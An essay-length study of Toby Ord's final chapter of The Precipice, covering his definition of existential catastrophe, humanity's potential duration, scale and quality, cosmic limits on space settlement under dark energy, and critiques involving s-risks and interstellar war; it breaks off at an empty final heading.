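# Toby Ord's vision of humanity's cosmic potential in The Precipice

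## What the chapter claims and how Ord argues for it

*The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, is about existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys humanity's longterm potential. Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University whose earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to try to do as much good as they can. He says he was reluctant to turn to the distant future because it felt much more abstract than the suffering of people already alive.

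The first part of the book explains why the subject matters. The second covers the risks, from asteroids to engineered pandemics and unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those people intended). The third discusses remedies. Ord calls the present era the Precipice. It began with the first atomic bomb, when humanity gained the power to destroy itself. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because he puts the existential risk this century at about one in six and no species could survive many centuries at that level of risk.

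"Our Potential" is the eighth and last chapter. Chapter 6 compares the risks, Chapter 7 proposes safeguards, and Chapter 8 describes what the safeguards would protect. Part of the book's case depends on this description. Ord gives five reasons to care about existential risk, based on the present, the future, the past, the virtues of humanity as a whole, and the possibility that Earth holds the only intelligent life in the universe. In a 2019 talk, he said that the reason based on the future inspires him most. That reason is empty without an account of what the future could contain.

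### What a catastrophe would destroy

The idea that extinction is bad mainly because it would destroy humanity's future predates Ord's book. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure...*, Ord (2020) traces it through several earlier thinkers. The journalist Jonathan Schell, writing about nuclear war in the 1980s, was the first person Ord knows of to insist that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone. The astronomer Carl Sagan contributed a mechanism, nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and the darkened Earth grows too cold for crops. Sagan also argued that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, a view that runs through *The Precipice*.

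In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit, later one of Ord's supervisors, made the point by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would also end humanity's future. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) widened the inquiry from nuclear war to every way humanity might go extinct. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later Ord's colleague at Oxford, widened it again to include any catastrophe that would ruin the future about as thoroughly as extinction would.

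Ord bases his definition of existential catastrophe on Bostrom's. He defines it as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, meaning the set of futures still open to humanity, whether or not it ever reaches them. A pathogen that killed everyone would leave only one future, a world without people. An unrecoverable collapse would leave a few more, all of them meagre. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, unable to rebuild civilisation.

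The remaining kind of catastrophe is lock-in, in which a social order or set of values becomes impossible to change. Ord's example in the 2020 essay is a totalitarian regime that lasts twenty years, long enough to put surveillance in every room of every house. AI systems that watch for suspicious behaviour might then keep it in power for another hundred years, by which time it would have even better tools. He does not know whether this is possible. If it is, the catastrophe happens when the regime takes hold, even though civilisation continues and there may be no deaths that day.

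The definition also covers less obvious cases, which Ord spells out in passages that the research group Convergence Analysis has collected. The loss can count even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. It also doesn't have to involve a visible disaster. If humanity's potential lies far above its present state, irrevocably giving up all further technological progress would count. Ord compares this to parents choosing never to educate their child, which causes no immediate pain but does lifelong damage.

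Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes cases where humanity squanders its future but could still have changed course. Arden Koehler raised such a case with him in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In it, humanity survives and then spends millions of years on a bad path that it could have left at any time. Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential, and he excludes it because there is no moment at which the better futures become unattainable.

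Kritika Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* that if the thing worth protecting is a set of open futures, that set includes futures full of war and genocide. Extinction removes those too, and it would be odd to count their removal as part of what makes extinction bad. She suggests either restricting the definition to good futures or saying that the loss is humanity's failure to fulfil its positive potential. Either change seems to work, and Ord leaves room for both, since he declines to say exactly how the set of possible futures determines the potential.

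In an earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) instead based their definition on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bad futures count as negative in this sum, so Maheshwari's puzzle does not arise. However, this approach requires probabilities for everything that might happen. Hilary Greaves surveys the choice between the two approaches in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. "Potential" suits Chapter 8 because it lets Ord describe what humanity could do without first estimating how likely humanity is to do it.

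### Duration, scale and quality

Ord measures this potential in three ways. *Duration* is how long humanity could last. He starts with the lifespans of other species, which suggest that humanity, at 200,000 years old, is still in its adolescence, and then turns to the much longer period for which Earth will stay habitable. *Scale* is how far humanity could spread. A foothold at one neighbouring star might open the way to the rest of the galaxy, and the outer limit is the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. *Quality* is how good life could be. Ord begins with removing familiar evils such as disease and oppression, then asks how life could be better than merely free of them.

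In the interview, Ord compares the three dimensions to a canvas, saying they show how much room there is for a masterpiece. He also asks listeners to imagine someone founding a village on the hills of Rome, with no idea how much that civilisation would one day affect. The canvas comparison also limits the claim, because a big canvas can hold a bad picture. A civilisation that filled the galaxy for a trillion years could still be miserable. Duration and scale raise the stakes in both directions, so the case for wanting such a future has to rest on its quality.

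According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Precipice*, Ord ends the chapter by turning from these prospects to human choices. He asks people alive today to keep humanity going so that later generations can shape their own future, and he does not prescribe an ideal society for them.

### Floors and ceilings

Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, found the book's visions surprisingly conservative. In one of them, humanity carries Earth's biosphere to another planet when the ageing Sun threatens to boil the oceans. Wiblin expected the best future to look very different from the world people happen to have now.

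Ord agreed that his vision might seem tame, and said this was deliberate. After twenty years of thinking about the subject, he has opinions about what is likely, but he did not expect readers to share them. So he kept to claims for which he thinks the arguments are solid, and offered his examples as lower bounds on what humanity could do without much more technology than it has now. One example is a recognisable continuation of human life with better art, happier lives, richer friendships and fewer early deaths. If people can do better by transforming themselves into something new, "all the better", but nobody has to want that to accept the argument.

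Ord had a second, more tactical reason for leaving out the radical changes to human bodies and minds that transhumanists want to make with technology. Such futures repel many readers, who find them alien and see no value in them. Readers who encounter genetic enhancement in a book also tend to assume that the whole argument depends on it, even when the author meant it as an embellishment. Ord did not want to spend his conversations with critics defending something his case does not need.

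The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If the lower bound on humanity's potential is already enormously valuable, then destroying that potential destroys at least that much value, whatever the true maximum is. But "lower bound" describes only part of the chapter's argument. On quality, *The Precipice* describes a world without agony and injustice as a lower bound and says that nobody has found an upper one. On duration and scale, Ord estimates the maximum instead, and in the 2020 essay he calls trillions of years and billions of worlds an "upper bound" on what humanity might achieve. Those larger figures also depend on technology that does not exist yet. Ord admits that nobody knows how to reach and settle other stars, but he is optimistic because there is no known fundamental obstacle and people learn quickly. These are reasonable grounds for saying that humanity could possibly reach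 those figures, but weaker grounds for treating them as a lower bound.

Koehler suggested that people might be so uncertain about the future that focusing on good scenarios seems too optimistic, given how bad things could get. Ord accepted that this could be right and repeated that he was describing the shape of humanity's potential, which need not be the most likely future. The actual future could therefore fall far below his lower bound on what humanity could achieve.

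### Whose potential

Ord denies that only human lives count in this picture. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If humans disappear, so does the capacity to assess the world and push it towards what is best, which is a loss for other animals too. He told Fitch that he thinks of humanity as a "steward" of value. His example is the biosphere, which the brightening Sun will kill in roughly a billion years unless somebody intervenes, and at present humans are the only candidates to do so.

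This description of humanity as a steward is rather generous. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, Ord (2020) himself lists the billions of animals in the modern meat industry among the victims of continuing injustice. But his claim is about what humanity is capable of, so a poor record does not refute it.

Ord leaves open what our descendants will become. His definition of humanity includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and Bostrom had likewise written that the species could change so much that it was no longer *Homo sapiens* without this being a catastrophe. Ord calls humanity today "pluripotent", a term biologists use for cells that can still develop into many kinds of tissue. Descendants might stay united, or they might settle millions of worlds and go separate ways. But Ord would not accept every successor. One of his examples of a catastrophe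 that people might willingly bring on themselves is a world in which they hand over to machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

### Three steps, in order

Ord derives from this what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then hold a Long Reflection, a period for working out what to do with its potential, and finally act on the conclusions.

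"Stays low" is the demanding part. *The Precipice* gives a numerical example, which the post *What is existential security* reproduces. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, or about 5% of the time it has survived so far. Now let the risk fall by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

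$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots \approx 0.905.$$

The product settles above 90% because the infinite series of risks adds up to only 10%. Achieving security therefore means dealing with the dangers at hand, which Ord likens to fighting the latest fire, and building institutions and habits that keep lowering the risk afterwards. The post adds that a constant risk would also be enough if it were very small, such as one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

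The Long Reflection could take centuries. Its questions would include how to govern many planets and how far people should alter their own bodies, and Ord thinks moral philosophy is badly prepared for them because philosophers have mostly studied which actions are wrong. Koehler wondered whether it would just look like politics, and Ord granted that public debate today is nowhere near good enough. Bostrom had already given a reason for patience in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that every delay in settling the stars loses an immense number of possible lives, but that even someone who cares only about the total should put safety before speed, because a small rise in the chance of getting there at all is worth more than arriving much sooner.

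Ord argues that only the first step is urgent, mainly because a later generation can take up the question of the ideal future with little lost by the wait, but cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. Acting before reflecting would also be rash, since some choices about the universe may be irreversible. The order of the steps makes sense under many moral views. Even if people should be pursuing something very strange, such as infinite value, they would have a better chance of achieving it after surviving the present danger.

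All of this treats humanity as a single planner. Maheshwari doubts that it is one, because a scattered population with no procedure for making joint decisions lacks what people usually require of a group agent. Ord's claim is about what humanity would do if it were coordinated, and he told Wiblin and Koehler that one should often think from other points of view. On that reading, Ord is ranking tasks without predicting whether governments will take them up.

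The ranking is open to challenge. Wiblin remarked that humanity seemed to him almost as likely to get through the danger and then settle for something "incredibly lame" as to fail to get through. Ord thinks later people can deal with that. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues instead that work on improving the futures in which humanity survives is comparable in priority to work on survival. The main disagreement seems to be over how much people today are determining the quality of the future. Ord already places the clearest cases under the first step, since he counts lock-in as an existential catastrophe. The remaining dispute is about influence that falls short of lock-in, such as institutions and values that later generations could change but in practice might not.

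## Physics and astronomy: how long and how far humanity could go

### From a million years to trillions

Ord's lowest estimate of how long humanity could last comes from the fossil record. In the book's first chapter, he writes that a mammal species typically survives about a million years, and that *Homo erectus*, a close relative of modern humans, survived almost two million. If humanity lasts a million years, it has some 800,000 left. Ord told Fitch that some other species have lasted hundreds of millions of years.

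Fossils are only a loose guide to how long humanity could last. The extinct species in the record died of natural causes, while humanity can defend itself against many such causes but can also destroy itself, a risk that fossils contain no information about. Humanity could get past these limits without spaceflight, but it would need to protect itself from asteroids and similar hazards and, above all, control the dangers it creates.

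The next limit is the brightening Sun, which leaves Earth roughly another billion habitable years. *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024), an article on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, links the end of the biosphere to the carbon-silicate cycle, in which weathering rock removes carbon dioxide from the air and volcanoes put it back. Heat speeds up the weathering, so plants eventually run short of carbon dioxide, and later the oceans evaporate. A reader commenting on the article suggests that humanity could outlast this by slowly moving Earth outwards or by removing mass from the Sun so that it burns less fiercely. Nobody knows how to do either, and the alternative is to leave Earth.

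Leaving the Solar System would give humanity much more time, because the smallest red dwarf stars burn for trillions of years. Ord is optimistic about reaching other stars because of the pace of progress so far. Only 68 years passed between the first powered aeroplane flight and the launch of a spacecraft that would leave the Solar System. But reaching another star is harder than leaving the Solar System. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and it has no means of stopping there.

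A civilisation that could draw energy from black holes would have a supply long after the stars went out. Ord's later paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7%. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that such a civilisation still could not last forever, because it could collect only a finite amount of energy and thinking always uses some. Hibernating for longer and longer periods would stretch the supply, but the civilisation would need an alarm clock to wake it, and any alarm clock would eventually fail.

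### From one star to a galaxy

Ord divides a voyage to another star into four phases, in which a ship must accelerate, survive the trip, decelerate and build a base. A settlement ship has to carry the means to stop, which makes it harder to launch, whereas a probe that only takes photographs can fly past its target. The base must then use local materials to grow into a society that can build its own ships.

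If it can do that, no ship has to cross the whole galaxy. Suppose ships average 1% of the speed of light, each hop covers ten light years, and a new settlement needs 1,000 years before it can launch anything. The frontier then advances ten light years every 2,000 years and crosses a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 20 million years. These numbers are only illustrative, but even if the frontier moved ten times more slowly, the crossing would take less time than Earth has left.

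### Six hours of sunlight

Galaxies are millions of light years apart, so travelling between them is harder than travelling between stars. The most detailed estimate Ord could draw on comes from *Eternity in six hours*, by two of his Oxford colleagues, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). They set out to show that a civilisation with the resources of one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means designing things that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, and that any possible task can be automated.

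The plan begins on Mercury, where machines cover one square kilometre with solar panels and use the power to mine the planet. They turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and supply power for faster mining. Mining grows exponentially, so the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. Electromagnetic launchers powered by the collectors then fire the probes.

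Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can already grow into a solar-powered factory for more acorns. The rest of the probe is mostly fuel for stopping. To bring a final mass $m_1$ to rest from speed $v$, a rocket with exhaust speed $u$ needs a starting mass of

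$$m_0 = m_1 \exp\left[\frac{c}{u}\,\operatorname{artanh}\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)\right],$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The exponential makes speed very expensive. A fission rocket needs about 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80%. So Armstrong and Sandberg matched each type of rocket to a speed that it could handle:

| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time using the Sun's captured output |
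|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The launch times already allow for losses in collecting the energy and firing the probes, and for sending spares. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little on a cosmic timescale.

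Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. Under the formula, the faster fusion exhaust assumed in *Space races*, a later technical report on the same problem, cuts the mass needed at 80% of light speed from 13.6 tonnes to about 300 kilograms. At 99% of light speed, a probe could survive hitting a dust grain of about a trillionth of a gram, but a grain of roughly a billionth of a gram would hit like a grenade. The plan therefore allows 40 probes per galaxy so that one gets through. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, the equation behind that number would give hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the farthest galaxies.

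The estimate shows that machines could get matter and instructions to another galaxy, but not that people could get there, since a 30-gram machine can't carry passengers. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, expects travellers to send the information needed to rebuild human bodies or minds on arrival, because shipping bodies would take enormous resources. The human future in other galaxies depends on this rebuilding, and nobody has done anything like it.

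### Why there is an edge

The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, however good their engineering. Ord explains why in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching. Gravity holds each group together, so the Milky Way will keep its 54 companions in the Local Group, but all other groups are moving away. Astronomers track the stretching with the scale factor $a(t)$, which equals 1 today and 2 when the distances between groups have doubled. They also use a map that stretches with space, so distant galaxies stay at roughly fixed positions on it. A light ray now crosses one light year of this map per year, but it will cross only half a light year per year once distances have doubled.

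Dark energy, the unknown energy that fills space and speeds up its expansion, settles the rest. If its density stays constant, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. In each such period light covers half as much of the map as in the one before, and a series of halving terms has a finite sum. The total distance that light leaving today can ever cover is

$$R = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)} \approx 16.5 \text{ billion light years}.$$

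The affectable universe, the region humanity could ever affect, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. The count is rough because nobody knows how many faint galaxies there are. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower partly because they counted only bright galaxies.

In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to travel from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours. Anyone living here then will be confined to the group's 55 galaxies, or to the single galaxy they eventually merge into. Travellers moving at a constant high speed would reach half of the accessible galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, when stars will still be burning.

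### What speed and delay cost

A ship that travels at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light could reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so at half of light speed an eighth of the galaxies are within reach, or about 2.5 billion. At a tenth of light speed, a thousandth are within reach, or about 20 million. Below 2% of light speed the calculation becomes unreliable, because it assumes galaxies are evenly spread, and such slow ships would not travel far enough for the unevenness to average out.

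Maintaining speed is also hard, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. Ships would need continuous thrust or stops along the way to accelerate again. Ord estimates that relying on this slowing for braking could reduce the distance they reach by up to half. This is consistent with the figures in *Eternity in six hours*, where a probe launched at half of light speed reaches about 4 billion light years if it coasts, compared with 8.25 billion at a constant speed.

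Distance would also break up the civilisation. Olson calculates that if settlers travel at close to light speed, seven-eighths of the volume they eventually settle will be too far away for its settlements ever to send a signal to Earth. At 26% of light speed, the share is still half.

Delaying expansion into space would put a surprisingly small share of galaxies out of reach. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year each year, which removes around three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total. Humanity would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies by waiting a million years and about 2% by waiting 100 million years. The loss would become large, around 20%, only with delays approaching a billion years.

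These small losses are why Ord, like Bostrom, puts safety before speed and rejects "a grand strategy of haste". A century's delay loses one part in 50 million of the galaxies humanity could reach. Ord puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century at about five in six. If the delay raised that chance by one percentage point, the expected number of galaxies reached would rise by 1.2%, some 600,000 times the loss. But this calculation covers only the loss from starting late. A century of waiting at today's level of risk would reduce the expected number by about a sixth, so the全 loss from waiting is small only if humanity uses the time to become safer.

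### If dark energy is changing

All these distances assume that dark energy is constant. Ord sorts the alternatives by a number called $w$, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density:

- At $w = -1$, dark energy has constant density, and the figures above hold.
- Between $-1$ and $-1/3$, expansion keeps accelerating, but less steeply. Reach is still finite.
- Above $-1/3$, acceleration stops and light can pass any number of galaxies, given time.
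- Below $-1$, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", which could leave much less time.

Humanity's resources might be limited even if its reach were not. Ord notes that most matter may decay before travellers arrive, and that other civilisations would probably get to much of it first.

When Ord wrote, measurements put $w$ within about 10% of $-1$. Evidence that $w$ changes over time has since grown stronger, and much of it comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which astronomers use to measure distances. DESI's second set of results draws on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, according to *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic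 Shear* (2026).

In March 2025 the DESI team combined these results with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness reveals their distance. A model in which dark energy changes over time fitted the data better than one in which it stays constant, by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on the supernova catalogue. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want five sigma before they claim a discovery.

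The strongest of those results fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma after the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated its supernovae. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how $w$ might vary and found preferences for varying dark energy of between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports 3.0 sigma when the Dark Energy Survey's full six-year data are combined with DESI and the Big Bang's afterglow, and 2.3 without the afterglow. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further support from a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae. These studies share much of their data, so they should not count as separate confirmations. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) proposes using supernovae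 from the new Rubin Observatory to pass five sigma, because DESI and the afterglow alone would probably reach only 3.9.

If dark energy changes over time, 16.5 billion light years may not be the limit of humanity's reach. The six-year analysis describes such a change with a straight line, $w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$, and its fit without the afterglow gives $w_0 = -0.84$ and $w_a = -0.53$. Extended into the future, that line crosses $-1/3$ when cosmic distances have roughly doubled. Acceleration would then end, and the limit would disappear. But astronomers fitted the line to the past, with wide margins of error, and dark energy may not follow it in the future. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls it a remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses, which would limit how long humanity could last as well as how far it could go.

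The limit of 16.5 billion light years on how far humanity could reach is provisional, because it assumes the standard model of cosmology. If dark energy is weakening, the true limit is probably larger, unless the universe collapses. The time left on Earth and the settlement of the Milky Way depend much less on whether dark energy is weakening.

### Could settlement be impossible?

Some critics doubt that humanity will get far enough for any of this to matter. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that people know far too little to settle even the nearest planets. Nobody has shown that humans can have healthy children in low gravity, or that a sealed habitat can supply a town with food and air for generations. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, is harsher in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He points to the radiation, thin air and toxic soil on Mars,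 and argues that Earth was a better place to live just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs than Mars is now.

These objections are strong against plans for a Martian city within decades, but weaker against Ord's argument, which gives humanity hundreds of millions of years and so loses almost nothing if settlement is delayed. The Weinersmiths also favour doing the research first and settling later. But more time won't help if some of the problems have no solution, and "no known obstacle" partly reflects how little anyone has tried. A self-sustaining settlement anywhere off Earth would be much better evidence that humanity can settle space than any calculation about probes.

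The Fermi paradox raises a different objection. If spreading between stars is feasible and intelligent life is not extremely rare, why has nobody arrived? *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation can keep up exponential growth, so any that tried would have collapsed or slowed down. That may well be true of growth in population and consumption, but settling space doesn't require exponential growth for long. A frontier moving at a fixed speed encloses a volume that grows with the cube of time, and even a slow one could fill the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that technology has a lower ceiling than they assumed, but reply that this ceiling would have to stop every species that ever tried to spread between stars.

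If settlement turns out to be impossible, Ord's vision would shrink enormously, but humanity would still have up to a billion years on Earth, thousands of times longer than it has existed.

### Sharing the universe

Other civilisations could also reduce what is available to humanity. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which travellers could already have reached Earth. Travellers who left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million. The apparent absence of such travellers is some evidence that spacefaring life is rare, which would leave more room for humanity, or that something usually stops civilisations from spreading, which would be bad news.

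An empty sky provides little evidence about fast-expanding civilisations that set out recently. Ord shows that one expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when it first became visible, and that one moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone saw it. Olson considers collisions between expanding civilisations possible and "even quite likely", depending on how far one trusts inferences from humanity's own place in cosmic history.

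Suppose humanity had neighbours 16.5 billion light years away on every side, and they set out at the same time and travelled as fast. The frontiers would meet halfway, leaving humanity about an eighth of the affectable universe, or 2.5 billion galaxies. Such competition would still give humanity little reason to hurry, because each year's delay would move the meeting point by at most half a light year, again reducing humanity's share by about one part in five billion. Even with neighbours ten times closer, waiting a million years would reduce it by only about 0.2%.

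## History and experience: how good the future could be

Ord bases his case for how good the future could be on how much human life has already improved and how good life is at its best.

### Two centuries of improvement

Before the Industrial Revolution, Ord writes, 19 out of 20 people lived on less than two dollars a day, adjusted for prices. Today one in ten do. The share of people who can read and write has risen from one in ten to more than eight in ten. Life expectancy was between 20 and 30 years for most of history since farming began, and is now 72. In 1800 the country with the highest life expectancy was Iceland, at 43 years, and now every country is above 50. Ord also sees moral progress in the growing recognition of the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities. He credits this progress to reformers and activists, since it did not come naturally with wealth.

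Ord knows that such lists can mislead. Farming brought centuries of harder work, poorer food and more disease, and he warns against picking episodes from history to tell a story of steady progress. Still, he thinks the trend of improvement over centuries is clear enough that pessimists should have to explain why it would stop now. The historian Thomas Macaulay was already complaining in 1830 that every generation thinks it has seen the best days.

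This record is good evidence that people can remove evils that once seemed permanent, but weaker evidence about the far future. Nearly all the gains in income, literacy and lifespan came in the last two centuries, a thousandth of humanity's history, and most of the failed predictions of decline date from before humanity could destroy itself. Some of the measures also have a limit. Literacy and poverty rates can't improve once everybody can read and nobody is poor, so their trends don't show how much better life could become after that.

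The figures also leave out animals. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, the philosopher who started the effective altruism movement with Ord, discuss farmed animals in *Better Futures*, an essay series Forethought published in 2025. They argue that the misery of tens of billions of these animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

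Ord thinks humanity can end the injustice of factory farming if it survives. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Koehler said that factory farming keeps growing even though more people object to it. Ord pointed to Britain's rising welfare standards and guessed that the proportion of vegetarians had gone up, but Koehler said it had been oddly flat. Ord then granted that a moral idea can become common sense within a generation, as environmentalism did, and still not determine what people do.

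### Life's best moments

Pain relief is Ord's simplest example of how much suffering people can remove. Anaesthetics and painkillers have taken away pain that earlier generations had to endure, and he told Fitch that people could remove far more. He uses peak experiences, which the book describes as "glimpses of raw joy, luminous beauty, soaring love", to suggest how good life could be. Because they are so much better than ordinary life, he takes them as a hint of what ordinary life could become, with new peaks above it.

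A peak experience proves that a human brain can be in that state for a while, but not that it could stay there. People get used to good fortune, and some of the best moments may be so good partly because they are rare. Ord says that physics, biology and psychology have revealed almost no limits on how good life could be, but nobody has a reliable way of measuring how good an experience is, so a limit would be hard to notice. It seems safe to me to say that ordinary days could be much more like today's good days, with less pain and depression. Ord's stronger claim, that life could reach heights "far beyond" anything people now know, is more speculative.

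### Changing human nature

Ord writes that our descendants might discover kinds of value that are unknown today, which he calls "music we lack the ears to hear". Experiencing them might require different minds. Genetic engineering or other changes to the brain could make better experiences possible, and according to The New York Review of Books, Ord imagines descendants exploring "modes of thought beyond our present understanding". But his lower bound on how good the future could be doesn't depend on these possibilities.

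Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2020 that, over very long periods, humanity will not remain *Homo sapiens* unless it puts a lot of effort into doing so. People could make that effort, let evolution continue, or direct it themselves. He hopes they will choose carefully "rather than just going gung-ho".

One danger is that people might change the standard by which they judge their lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances, and then nobody would complain. Enhancement could also divide humanity into those with short natural lives and those with extraordinarily long and wonderful ones. So Ord can set enhancement aside when he describes the next few centuries, but he has to decide how to treat it in a vision that covers millions of years.

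### Could a bigger future be a worse one?

Everything so far assumes that the good in a larger future would outweigh the bad. Some writers fear the opposite and warn of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers might bring factory farming to new planets, or spread wild animals there, many of which live short and painful lives. They might also create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as property.

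The philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out a way to weigh the two sides, using a model by David Althaus. It needs two numbers. The *n-rate* is a value judgement about how much good it takes to make up for one unit of bad. The *e-ratio* is a forecast of how much good the future will contain for each unit of bad. In a simple version, if the future holds $G$ units of good and $B$ of bad, its value is

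$$V = G - nB = B(e-n), \qquad e = \frac{G}{B}.$$

The future is worth having if $e$ is greater than $n$. Doubling the size of civilisation without changing its character doubles $V$, whether $V$ is positive or negative.

Althaus suggests finding your n-rate by imagining a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in utopia, then asking how many happy people there would have to be before you would create it. If your answer is 10,000, your n-rate is 100. MacAskill's estimate, which allows for uncertainty about ethics, is between 4 and 10. Someone who thinks only suffering counts would not create this world for any number of happy people, so no forecast could make expansion attractive to them.

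Gottlieb expects the e-ratio to be fairly high, because much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. People want meat but mostly don't want animals to suffer, so they may switch once meat grown without animals is good and cheap. Space settlement could speed this up, since livestock would be impractical in a colony. But the same reasoning can be less hopeful for digital minds. If the cheapest way to get work done involved digital workers that suffer, people might use them without noticing or caring.

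His definition of an s-risk is also rather narrow. A bigger population will almost always contain more suffering in total, so he applies the term only where lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. A galaxy where one life in a thousand was pure agony could fall outside the definition, even though it contained more agony than all of history.

### War between settlements

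Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space is among the greatest threats to humanity. Gottlieb describes six dangers that Deudney sees. Space would provide new ways to wage war, and the technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer them at Earth. Settlers might drop restraints on dangerous technologies, or fall under totalitarian rule. They might grow so different from people on Earth that each side saw the other as alien. Finally, expansion could bring hazards nobody has thought of yet.

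Gottlieb answers several of these. Asteroid defences spread across the Solar System could reach more asteroids, and reach them sooner, than defences launched from Earth, so the total danger from asteroids might fall even if deliberate attacks became more likely. He also doubts that settlers would relax controls on superintelligent AI, because distance would not protect them from it. But he concedes that "there really may be an issue" with war between peoples who have grown apart.

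Nobody could govern an interstellar civilisation from one place. Kevin Kohler, whose work Gottlieb uses, estimated from the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that government breaks down when a message takes more than about three months to arrive. A signal reaches Mars in minutes but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Distance would also make attacks slow and expensive, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that solar systems may be easier to defend than to conquer. That might reduce wars between stars, but nobody could then rescue the victims of a cruel government in another solar system.

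On balance, Gottlieb leans towards settling space, but without much confidence. Ord argues that people don't have to build futures they would hate. He counts the power to choose well as part of humanity's potential, and suggests that people could decide before they spread out whether different civilisations need a constitution to stop them becoming warlike. This answers the charge that his vision recommends expansion whatever the consequences, but it won't reassure someone who expects humanity to choose badly. For that person, the case for preserving humanity's potential depends on whether its choices can be improved.

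### Surviving without flourishing

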